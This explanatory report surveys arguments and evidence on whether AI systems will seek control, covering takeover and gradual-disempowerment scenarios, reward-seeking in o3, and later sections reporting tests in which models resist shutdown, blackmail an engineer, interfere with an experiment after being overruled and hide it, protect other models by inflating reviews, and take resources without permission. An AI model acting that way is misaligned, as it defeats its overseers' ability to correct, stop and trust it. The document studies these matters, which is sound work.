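Grace anticipated why mathematics might differ from the Manhattan Project. If the hardest problem any mathematician can solve is at level 9, humanity as a whole can't solve a level 10 problem either. The first AI to solve one is then only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it has already overtaken humanity as a whole. This seems to be roughly what has happened in parts of mathematics.

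Taking control of the world is much more like building a bomb than proving a theorem. Most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories, and an AI that sought control would need factories, power stations and probably human allies too. Grace thinks the total amount of AI work matters, so AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

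Hinton's pessimism looks justified for AI systems that are that numerous and can keep their own machines running. Until AI systems reach that point, people would have a great deal of leverage if they noticed the danger in time and agreed to act. An AI that weighed its chances would therefore have good reason to wait before trying to take control.

### Losing control without a contest

Control could also pass to AI systems without any of them seeking it, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people. Voters and shoppers also steer them deliberately, but this dependence may matter more. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of GDP, and consumers, most of whom earn their money by working, account for about 70 percent of spending. Even dictators depend on soldiers, who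 can refuse to shoot.

AI could remove this dependence through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose one insurance company has its staff approve every claim, which takes two days and costs $40. A rival lets an AI system settle claims in a minute for $1. Customers move to the rival, and the first company has to copy it or shrink. Nobody at either company wanted to give power to AI, and the AI's only goal was to settle claims. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on banks, ministries and armies, because a country that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that doesn't.

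These effects could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit lobbying for rules that let them replace more. A government could tax those companies and distribute the money, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries funded by oil revenue, whose rulers often have less need to listen to the public.

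The oil comparison is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it still is. But Norway taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a state that hardly needed its people.

In the milder version of the scenario, people stay rich but no longer have much say in their society's direction. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues liken people in such an economy to farmed cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

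That simile fits where people might end up, but not how they would get there. Junglefowl came to depend on villages they had never run, whereas people would be handing over power they now hold to systems they built, because each step was useful.

Gradual disempowerment can also happen without a drive to dominate or a very wide intelligence gap. The AI only has to be better value than a person at enough jobs. LeCun's argument that intelligence brings no wish to rule therefore doesn't address it. Making each AI do what its users ask isn't enough to prevent it either, since the insurer's AI already does that.

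The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance that might stop the process, such as strikes, new laws or a change in public opinion. Jedlička borrows the image of an invention opening a door that people decide whether to walk through from a history of military technology.

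There is already some evidence of resistance. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek article, cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. Gradual disempowerment could well stall or reverse. But the argument of Kulveit and colleagues depends on choices such as which insurer to use, and a person who campaigns against a data centre can still choose the cheaper one. They also expect countries and companies that hold back to lose out to competitors, so resistance would have to be international to last.

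The process also seems slower than some people expected. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that people who thought AI would inevitably displace humans had overestimated the pace. He said they would probably have predicted much higher joblessness if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also reports that he conceded he could be wrong, particularly if companies run entirely by AI start to beat ones run by humans.

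### The dispute over handing over decisions

People might also hand over control on purpose. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should. Mills reported on 25 November that some employees at Anthropic had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. If AI demonstrably makes better decisions and saves lives, refusing to let it decide starts to look irrational or even unethical.

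Mills linked this view to remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

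Leaders of rival companies disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" even if another arrangement would be more efficient. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted limits on how far AI could develop its own successors without human supervision. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

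Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since all these companies sell systems that take over more and more human work. The stated positions on who should govern are very close, but some critics doubt Amodei's. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

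Amodei's distinction is clear for driving a car but less clear for government, because much of governing consists of tasks such as deciding benefit claims, drafting regulations and choosing which companies to inspect. If AI systems did nearly all of this, elected politicians could keep the final say and still have little idea what they were approving. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

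Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Ball, who says he despises the idea, calls it a "silent consensus" because people share the intuition that a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. An employee of a large AI company told Ruxandra Teslo (2026), for *Handing over humanity*, that he would not prefer rule by a superintelligence but could see no other outcome. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

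In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman make the less drastic proposal of limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Limiting the intelligence gap would make it harder for an AI to seize control by outwitting everyone. It would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because an AI doesn't have to be much smarter than a claims handler to replace one.

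## Does it matter that people build the AI?

People make AI systems deliberately and can try to make ones that don't want control, whereas chickens had no influence over what humans became. Breeders determined how fast modern chickens grow and how often they lay, so AI developers resemble the breeders much more than the chickens. If developers have enough influence over an AI's goals, the AI wouldn't want to take over even if it were far more intelligent than humans.

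### What the makers get to choose

Developers choose the text that a language model first learns to predict. Hinton thinks this choice matters. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he asks whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. The next stage is largely reinforcement learning, in which a person or an automatic grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer decides what earns a high score, and can also test the finished model and refuse to release it, an option chickens never had with humans.

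Companies use these choices to shape a model's character as well as its abilities. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how Anthropic made character training a separate stage for its Claude models. In 2023 the company published a constitution for Claude, with principles taken from sources including the UN's Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Anthropic uses these principles when generating Claude's training data.

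LeCun often compares future AI systems to a staff of brilliant assistants, and says he likes working with people smarter than himself. A good staff member can outthink the boss on every subject without wanting the boss's job, and most people who have worked in an office have met someone like this. Unlike a boss, who has to choose from whoever applies, a developer can in principle produce the temperament it wants and copy it into every assistant.

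There is some evidence that developers can do this. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote training conversations that reward 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and protecting people's ability to make their own decisions. These conversations made up only 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests designed by other people and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

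When the added conversations were all about health, the model's behaviour also improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating at programming. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main result on one openly available model but found much weaker effects on others, possibly because their training data was worse or the newer models had less room to improve.

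Developers can also correct particular faults once they know about them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), described most current language models as "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call whether to prefer the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, to those of a typical human, but he was still very worried about future systems.

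### Breeding a friendly fox

An experiment with foxes suggests how far selection can change temperament. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, and Lyudmila Trut later ran the work for decades. According to Trut's 1999 account, they started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter regularly offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and the team graded the foxes' reactions at seven or eight months old. Foxes that fled or bit got the lowest grade. The top grade, which the team added later, was for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs.

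The team let only the tamest foxes breed, usually no more than 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females. It gave the foxes no training and little human contact, so that any change would come from breeding rather than upbringing. By the tenth generation, 18 percent of pups were in the top grade for tameness, and by the twentieth, 35 percent were. The researchers also bred a line for aggression. Those foxes snarl and lunge at visitors, though nobody supposes that they differ much in intelligence from the tame ones.

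In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced Belyaev's foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from those farms show friendly foxes, and some with white patches, long before Belyaev began. His foxes were therefore not really wild to start with. Lord and colleagues mainly wanted to challenge the popular claim that breeding for tameness alone had produced floppy ears, patchy coats and other features of domestic animals. Trut and other researchers disputed parts of their account. The criticism weakens the finding about temperament much less, because the tame and aggressive lines came from similar farm stock and turned out very differently.

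Belyaev's foxes are also relevant to Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, which he made in a 2025 television interview quoted by Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Someone who raises a tiger cub can influence its habits but not its inherited nature, whereas Belyaev changed what the foxes inherited. An AI developer has at least as much influence as Belyaev had, because training can alter every connection in the model's network.

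### A test that the foxes didn't understand

A fox doesn't know that its reaction to a hand will decide whether it breeds. It can't pretend to be friendly for seven months and then bite someone. Belyaev's test therefore measured roughly what he cared about.

A language model may have a lot of information about how its developer trains and tests it. In this respect it is closer to the brilliant assistant in Hinton's story about a dim chief executive. LeCun describes the same kind of office, and both men agree that the outcome depends on what the assistant wants, but they disagree about how easily the boss can shape what she wants. If the chief executive interviewed a hundred candidates and asked each whether she wanted his job, an ambitious candidate would know to say no, so he would learn little from the interviews.

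Training has the same weakness, because it rewards what the grader can measure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game. The AI learned to run to the right, which worked as long as the coin was on the right. The AI wasn't deceiving anyone. Both goals led to the same behaviour during training, so the rewards couldn't favour the one the researchers intended.

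A more capable model could learn to aim directly at the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model that aims to do what its developer intends. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make a model believe that the grader would reward something different from what the developer intended.

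They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what o3's grader rewards and what OpenAI's leaders want.
2. They trained one copy of a saved version on documents that described a grader who rewards finishing the task and leaders who value honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences.
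3. They gave both copies programming tasks in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

They put these claims in training documents because a model that read them in the task instructions might suspect a test. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
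|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it had not simply become more dishonest. The gap between each version's two figures grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one, and in many cases the model's written reasoning discussed what the grader would reward. The documents that convinced it that the grader rewarded honesty also stated that OpenAI's leaders cared more about finishing the task, so its honesty in that condition wasn't obedience to the leaders.

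Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of programming tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party for each model.

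These results apply to unfinished, unreleased versions of one OpenAI model, on programming tasks where graders are easy to notice. In December 2026, vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 may have been less capable or had less of the kind of training that encourages reward-seeking, but this result is a good reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

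A model that seeks the grader's approval doesn't necessarily have power as a goal. It might behave very well while people control the grader and can judge the model's work. But if nobody is checking, or the people checking can't tell good work from bad, it has no particular reason to do what its developer wants. A capable enough model of this kind might also try to take over whatever process awards the reward. Control would then be an instrumental goal, serving a final goal that no developer meant to create.

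Paul Christiano helped to develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*), and he saw meaningful risks within six to twelve months. He thinks this training teaches AI systems to get high scores rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. His expertise is a reason to take his alarm seriously. But the scoring problem alone doesn't imply a three-year timeline, which also depends on how quickly AI becomes capable of taking over and how often developers fail to notice what their models have learned.

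### Traits that nobody selected

Even a breeder with a perfect test would get some surprises. Darwin warned that anyone who selects for one feature "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". Heart trouble in fast-growing chickens is one example.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the same mathematics describes what happens to a language model. The Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average level of a trait changes between generations, also gives the change after one step of training:

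change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E[w × Δs]

Here s is how strongly an answer shows some trait, and w is the factor by which the training step multiplies that answer's probability. Cov(w, s), the covariance, is positive if answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. The second part covers changes in the trait score of a given answer. It is zero for a trait visible in the answer itself, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

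A trait can spread without being rewarded. Suppose, for example, that a user suggests an answer to each question, and the grader rewards only correct answers. One training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and that of every wrong answer by two-thirds.

| Type of answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and follows the user's suggestion | 30% | 45% |
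| Correct, and goes against it | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong, and follows it | 20% | 13.3% |
| Wrong, and goes against it | 40% | 26.7% |

After the step, the model follows the user's suggestion about 58 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. The grader didn't use the suggestion, but answers that agreed with it were more often correct, so the model became more likely to follow it.

Soubki and colleagues then tried this with a small language model, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. They rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half of the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. With four options, a hint that is right half of the time is twice as likely to be right as a guess, so following the hints was a successful strategy for a weak model. The experiment is tiny by industry standards,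 but it is a clear case of a developer choosing the reward carefully and still getting a trait it didn't ask for.

This doesn't imply that the extra traits will be dangerous. OpenAI's health conversations presumably made its model more honest about other subjects in much the same way. The equation applies to any trait, and whether a trait spreads depends on whether it correlates with high scores.

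A reward-seeking AI could score well on almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a way to measure the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. Its framework predicts that spreading the same amount of training over more varied tasks will favor strategies that work in many settings. Suppose a company runs 1,000 practice attempts. If they all use one kind of task, a trick suited to that task can help 1,000 times. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds, each such trick can help only ten times, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 1,000. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can similarly make reward-seeking win out even if it starts out very rare.

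This is awkward for developers because varied training is also the obvious way to stop a model from learning a narrow trick. An AI that had seen coins on the left as well as the right would not have learned simply to run right. But variety would also favour a sincere wish to do what the developer intends, because that is useful in every task too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* accepts that reward-seeking and similar motives are far from certain to arise, especially if developers find ways for well-intentioned models to score just as highly.

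### Companies as breeders

Zador and LeCun argued that AI has no drive to dominate because it never went through natural selection. Hinton answers that competition between companies has a similar effect to natural selection. Lichtenberg reports Hinton's view that millions of years of fighting between bands of apes left people loyal to their own group and capable of being very nasty to others. Hinton said companies are now racing "to make the smartest possible AI that can do the most things", and he expects this to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us".

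He is right that AI systems go through selection. Training selects among possible answers, and the market selects among finished models when customers abandon some and companies build on others. But the kind of selection matters a great deal. Ferocity may have helped apes who fought neighbouring bands, but a model does well if customers like it, and few customers want an assistant that tries to dominate them. Thousands of years of selection by people mostly made farm animals more docile.

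A better reason to worry about competition is that it can remove traits that cost money. A hen that wants to hatch her eggs stops laying and sits on the nest for weeks. Breeders selected against this habit because a farmer whose hens often stopped laying would have lost business to one whose hens laid all year. Hens of the main commercial egg-laying breeds now seldom sit on eggs. Similarly, an AI that stops to ask permission or declines to cut corners may look worse than a rival that just gets the job done. A company under enough pressure could train those habits away, even if everyone there valued them.

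Hinton told the same audience that a company interested in humanity's future would try many ways of developing better beings, while one that wanted to be worth a trillion dollars would just build a huge computer. This contrast is a bit too simple, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both funded work on making models better behaved. Still, a company can easily measure whether its model writes better code than a rival's, but would struggle to measure whether the model would give up power when asked.

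### Could developers build a mother?

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed making AI care about people as a mother cares about her baby. He argued that trying to keep superintelligent systems submissive would fail because they would find ways around any restraint. He said that most superintelligent systems with maternal instincts would not want to get rid of those instincts, because they wouldn't want people to die. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to build such systems.

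LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of something he had suggested for years. He would design AI so that it could only pursue the objectives people gave it, with built-in limits, such as obedience to humans and empathy, that would work as instincts do in animals. Despite their public quarrel, he and Hinton both expect an AI's motives to depend on what people put into it. LeCun treats getting those motives right as an engineering problem that developers will solve, while Hinton is unsure that they will solve it in time.

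Other critics dislike the goal itself. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, said at the same conference that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is strong, because a mother makes most of her baby's decisions for it. Good mothers let their children take over as they grow up, but humanity would not grow up into a superintelligence. People who succeeded in building a maternal superintelligence would probably be safe and comfortable, but they might never again decide anything important.

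Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* rejects the proposal's premise that AI will want control. The essay argues that language models produce plausible text and want nothing, so maternal feelings would have nothing to counteract. It also argues that people who hear a model say "I" mistake its language for a mind. According to Lichtenberg, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about Hinton's speech in New York, writing that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" rather than beings.

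These are sensible warnings against taking a chatbot's descriptions of its feelings at face value, but they don't show that a model can't steer towards an outcome, which is all that "wanting" has to mean here. Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader, rather than asking it what it wanted, and its behaviour changed. This gives reason to expect certain actions from it, whether or not it has an inner life. *Thoughts on Hinton* is more convincing when it argues that AI companies could use persuasive chatbots to steer people for the companies' own benefit, which would not require the AI to have wishes of its own.

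Developers trying to give an AI maternal instincts could only reward behaviour that looks caring, and would still have to find out whether the care was real. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, explains that what matters is how an AI behaves when it has a real chance of succeeding if it goes rogue. Belyaev could test his animals by putting his hand in the cage, but nobody can safely give an AI such a chance as a test. Developers have to train and check the AI in situations where it can do little harm, then hope that the same motives hold in situations where it could do a great deal of harm.

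### What human text teaches about weaker minds

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people's attitudes to chickens. beSpacific's *What if AI treats humans the way we treat animals?* reproduces a Vox passage arguing that people excuse cruelty to animals by appealing to their own "purportedly superior intellect". A superintelligence that learned to reason that way could make the same excuse for mistreating people.

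Nautilus' *AI’s Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) describes some informal tests of chatbots. One test, in October 2023, was a question about the ethics of a farmer who poisons the animals on his neighbour's farm. OpenAI's models usually objected to the harm to the neighbour but not to the suffering of chickens, pigs or fish. They were more likely to mention cruelty if the animals were dogs or cats. By November 2025, ChatGPT listed the suffering of the fish as an ethical issue. When GPT-5.1 was asked at least ten times for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues, it included animal welfare in about six runs out of ten, but never in the top three. The models still gave recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs.

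Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues studied this more systematically in 2025, using 1,003 test items about the treatment of animals. The models were good at recognising statements that discriminated against animals because of their species, but rarely condemned them. They often excused harm to farmed animals that they would not excuse if it were done to other animals. On questionnaires they expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people do, but when they had to choose, they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals.

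Most of this is to be expected from systems that learn from human writing, and some of it is good for humans. A model that values humans more than other animals has a reason to protect humans, however clever it becomes. But Jotautaitė and colleagues also found that the models showed no preference for the human when told that a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, and tended to favour the animal when told it was more capable. They tentatively suggest that the models' preferences may depend on mental capacity rather than species.

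The principles "humans matter more" and "cleverer beings matter more" both rank people above chickens, so the distinction makes little difference there. It is important for a superintelligence, which would matter more than we do under the second principle and could regard our interests roughly as we regard a hen's. Many people think they believe the second principle but really believe the first, since they wouldn't accept that a brilliant surgeon's suffering counts for more than a small child's.

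These attitudes bear on how an AI would treat people if it had power over them, but they don't show that it would try to get that power. Many people who eat chicken would hate to run a chicken farm, and a model can recommend a chicken recipe without seeking control over anything. Its training data also includes the arguments of Jains, vegetarians and animal welfare campaigners, and the changes between 2023 and 2025 suggest that its attitudes are not fixed. But if people gradually handed important decisions to AI because it decided faster or better, its view of weaker minds would matter even if it never sought power.

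## Do more capable AI systems seek more control?

If greater intelligence led to a desire for control, more capable AI systems should already seek control more than weaker ones do. Researchers can test this by putting models of very different ability in the same situation.

A fair test would give every model the same task, instructions and incentives, and a chance to take something it hadn't been offered, such as money, system access or protection from shutdown. If greater intelligence brings an intent to control, stronger models should take it more often. One strong model doing so proves little, since a weaker one might have done the same. The incentives matter because a model that breaks a rule only when it can't otherwise finish its task is probably just trying to finish it.

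A rising rate of blocked shutdowns could also simply mean that models are becoming more competent, because a model that can't work out how to block a shutdown won't block one, whatever its goals.

### What models say they want

In an early large comparison in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had language models write thousands of test questions, including some about whether the model would like more resources or would object to a change in its goals. Larger models, which are usually more capable, more often said they would. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions that, in the same work, models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.

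The finding about size is what we would expect if greater intelligence led to an intent to control. But the models were answering a questionnaire, and their answers had no consequences for them. They had learned from human writing, in which most characters want to survive and fictional computers tend to resist being shut down. A larger model is better at continuing a text as a person would, so it could give more of these answers without having a stronger drive to survive. The finding about shutdown came from changing the models' training, so it is evidence about the effects of training rather than intelligence.

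In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked newer models Perez's questions many times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about disconnecting it. This suggests that the model has no stable preference about being disconnected.

A model's behavior may also differ from its stated preferences. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model must recommend whether to keep an AI system or replace it, rather than report its own wishes. In one version the model plays the system that faces replacement, and in the other it plays the newcomer, with the same performance figures in both. If the model recommends keeping the old system in the first version and replacing it in the second, its recommendation depends on its role.

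The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 percent better than the old one. Models playing the old system invented drawbacks to switching but dismissed them when playing the new one. The bias is real, and a questionnaire would miss it. But human job candidates have it too, and the models may only be arguing for the side they were assigned, as a lawyer would.

### Blackmail and the off-switch

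In 2025, tests of models' behavior attracted much more attention than questionnaires had. Anthropic put models in a simulated office, where they learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace them and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the scenario left the model with two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

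Anthropic tested 16 models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its summary that models from every developer sometimes did harmful things "when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". The five models above were among the leaders at the time, so we can learn little about the effect of ability from the difference between 79 and 96 percent. The experiment shows that a model can choose blackmail without anyone suggesting it, but not how often it would do so if it could also, say, ask the engineer to reconsider.

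Palisade Research, a safety organisation, tested whether models would let someone switch them off. The models were solving simple maths problems when they learned that their computer would shut down before they could finish. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and several resisted, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some conditions, a model sabotaged the shutdown in as many as 97 percent of trials.

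These models had instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they couldn't follow both. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the test and found that the resistance disappeared when they told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because some models interfered even when Palisade explicitly told them not to. But if one extra sentence removes a behaviour, the model probably misjudged what the user wanted and wasn't determined to survive.

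Clearer priorities also reduced blackmail. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports a rerun of Anthropic's experiment on five newer models. Warnings and threats did little. Instructions that ranked the model's duties, somewhat like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, worked better the more specific they were. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 behaved well in every run, but ten runs of each version could easily miss a rare failure.

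### Newer models, old traps

*From 8B to Frontier*, a larger replication, covered models ranging from a small open model to several leading models of 2026. In its simulations, a model could blackmail someone, leak secrets or cause someone's death.

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking secrets | Causing a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

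Which company made a model seems to matter more here than how capable it is. Misbehavior rises with capability across the top two rows of the table and falls across the bottom two. Qwen 2.5 7B may have been too weak to notice that it could use blackmail. DeepSeek V3.2 is much more capable and did nearly everything the scenarios made possible. The models in the last row are more capable still, and they almost never misbehaved, even when told that no human would review their actions.

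AI companies usually publish a new model with a system card, a document that reports the model's safety tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's later cards describe substantial progress on the blackmail test. By then the test was famous, and a developer can correct a known fault without correcting others like it, so Lynch and colleagues looked for new faults.

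In one simulation, an AI agent works at a laboratory that plans to remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws its consent. The agent has objected, and the project leader has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models never hid one in a combined 200 runs, but most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team.

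Of four successive versions of Claude Opus, Opus 4.5 intervened in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Lynch and colleagues warn that twenty runs are too few to rank models, and they had tuned the scenario partly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, the intervention rate does not appear to rise steadily from one version to the next.

A model that passes one well-known test may still fail a similar one. GPT-5.2 never misbehaved when the earlier test was repeated on five models, but it did worse in a study described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Researchers at two Californian universities asked AI agents to evaluate other AI models at a fictional company. All seven models tested, including GPT-5.2, acted to protect another model from shutdown at significant rates, for instance by inflating its performance review.

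### Ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office tasks that were more ordinary than blackmail scenarios, which are designed to provoke. Each task had an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team is running out of money for its computing services, and the agent can either cut costs and ask for an extension or take credits from another team without permission.

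The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Google models accounted for 57 of the 86. Gemini 3 Flash took them in 17.3 percent of its runs and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent, so greater ability made no visible difference between those two. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both among the strongest models in the test, never took them.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also changed one circumstance at a time. When they made the approved procedure fail, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When they described success as critical or the stakes as existential, almost nothing changed. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it less if it didn't help with the task. These results are what one would expect from an agent trying to finish its task, whereas a drive to dominate should also appear when the approved procedure works.

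*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven leading models by having them look after a computer system, where they could give themselves extra access or make themselves harder to remove. The models sought power in an estimated 0 to about 5 percent of cases, depending on the model. To check that their method could detect power-seeking, the researchers also told models outright to seek power, and the method caught every case. Cheating on the task was a more noticeable problem.

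*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to shutdown requests, using 63,000 tests. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of agents at work and let each model respond. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. In separate runs without signatures, the researchers used plain requests and also fake ones hidden in files that the agent had to read. The right response to a fake request was to carry on. The table gives results for one set of computing tasks.

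| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

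The model that resisted most often with a signature available was Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small one. Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the most capable, always stopped when a signature was available, but carried on in almost a quarter of cases without one. The middle column alone would have made it look unwilling to stop, when it may have doubted that the request was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely resisted in either column, but it also obeyed most of the fakes, so it may be willing to stop for anyone.

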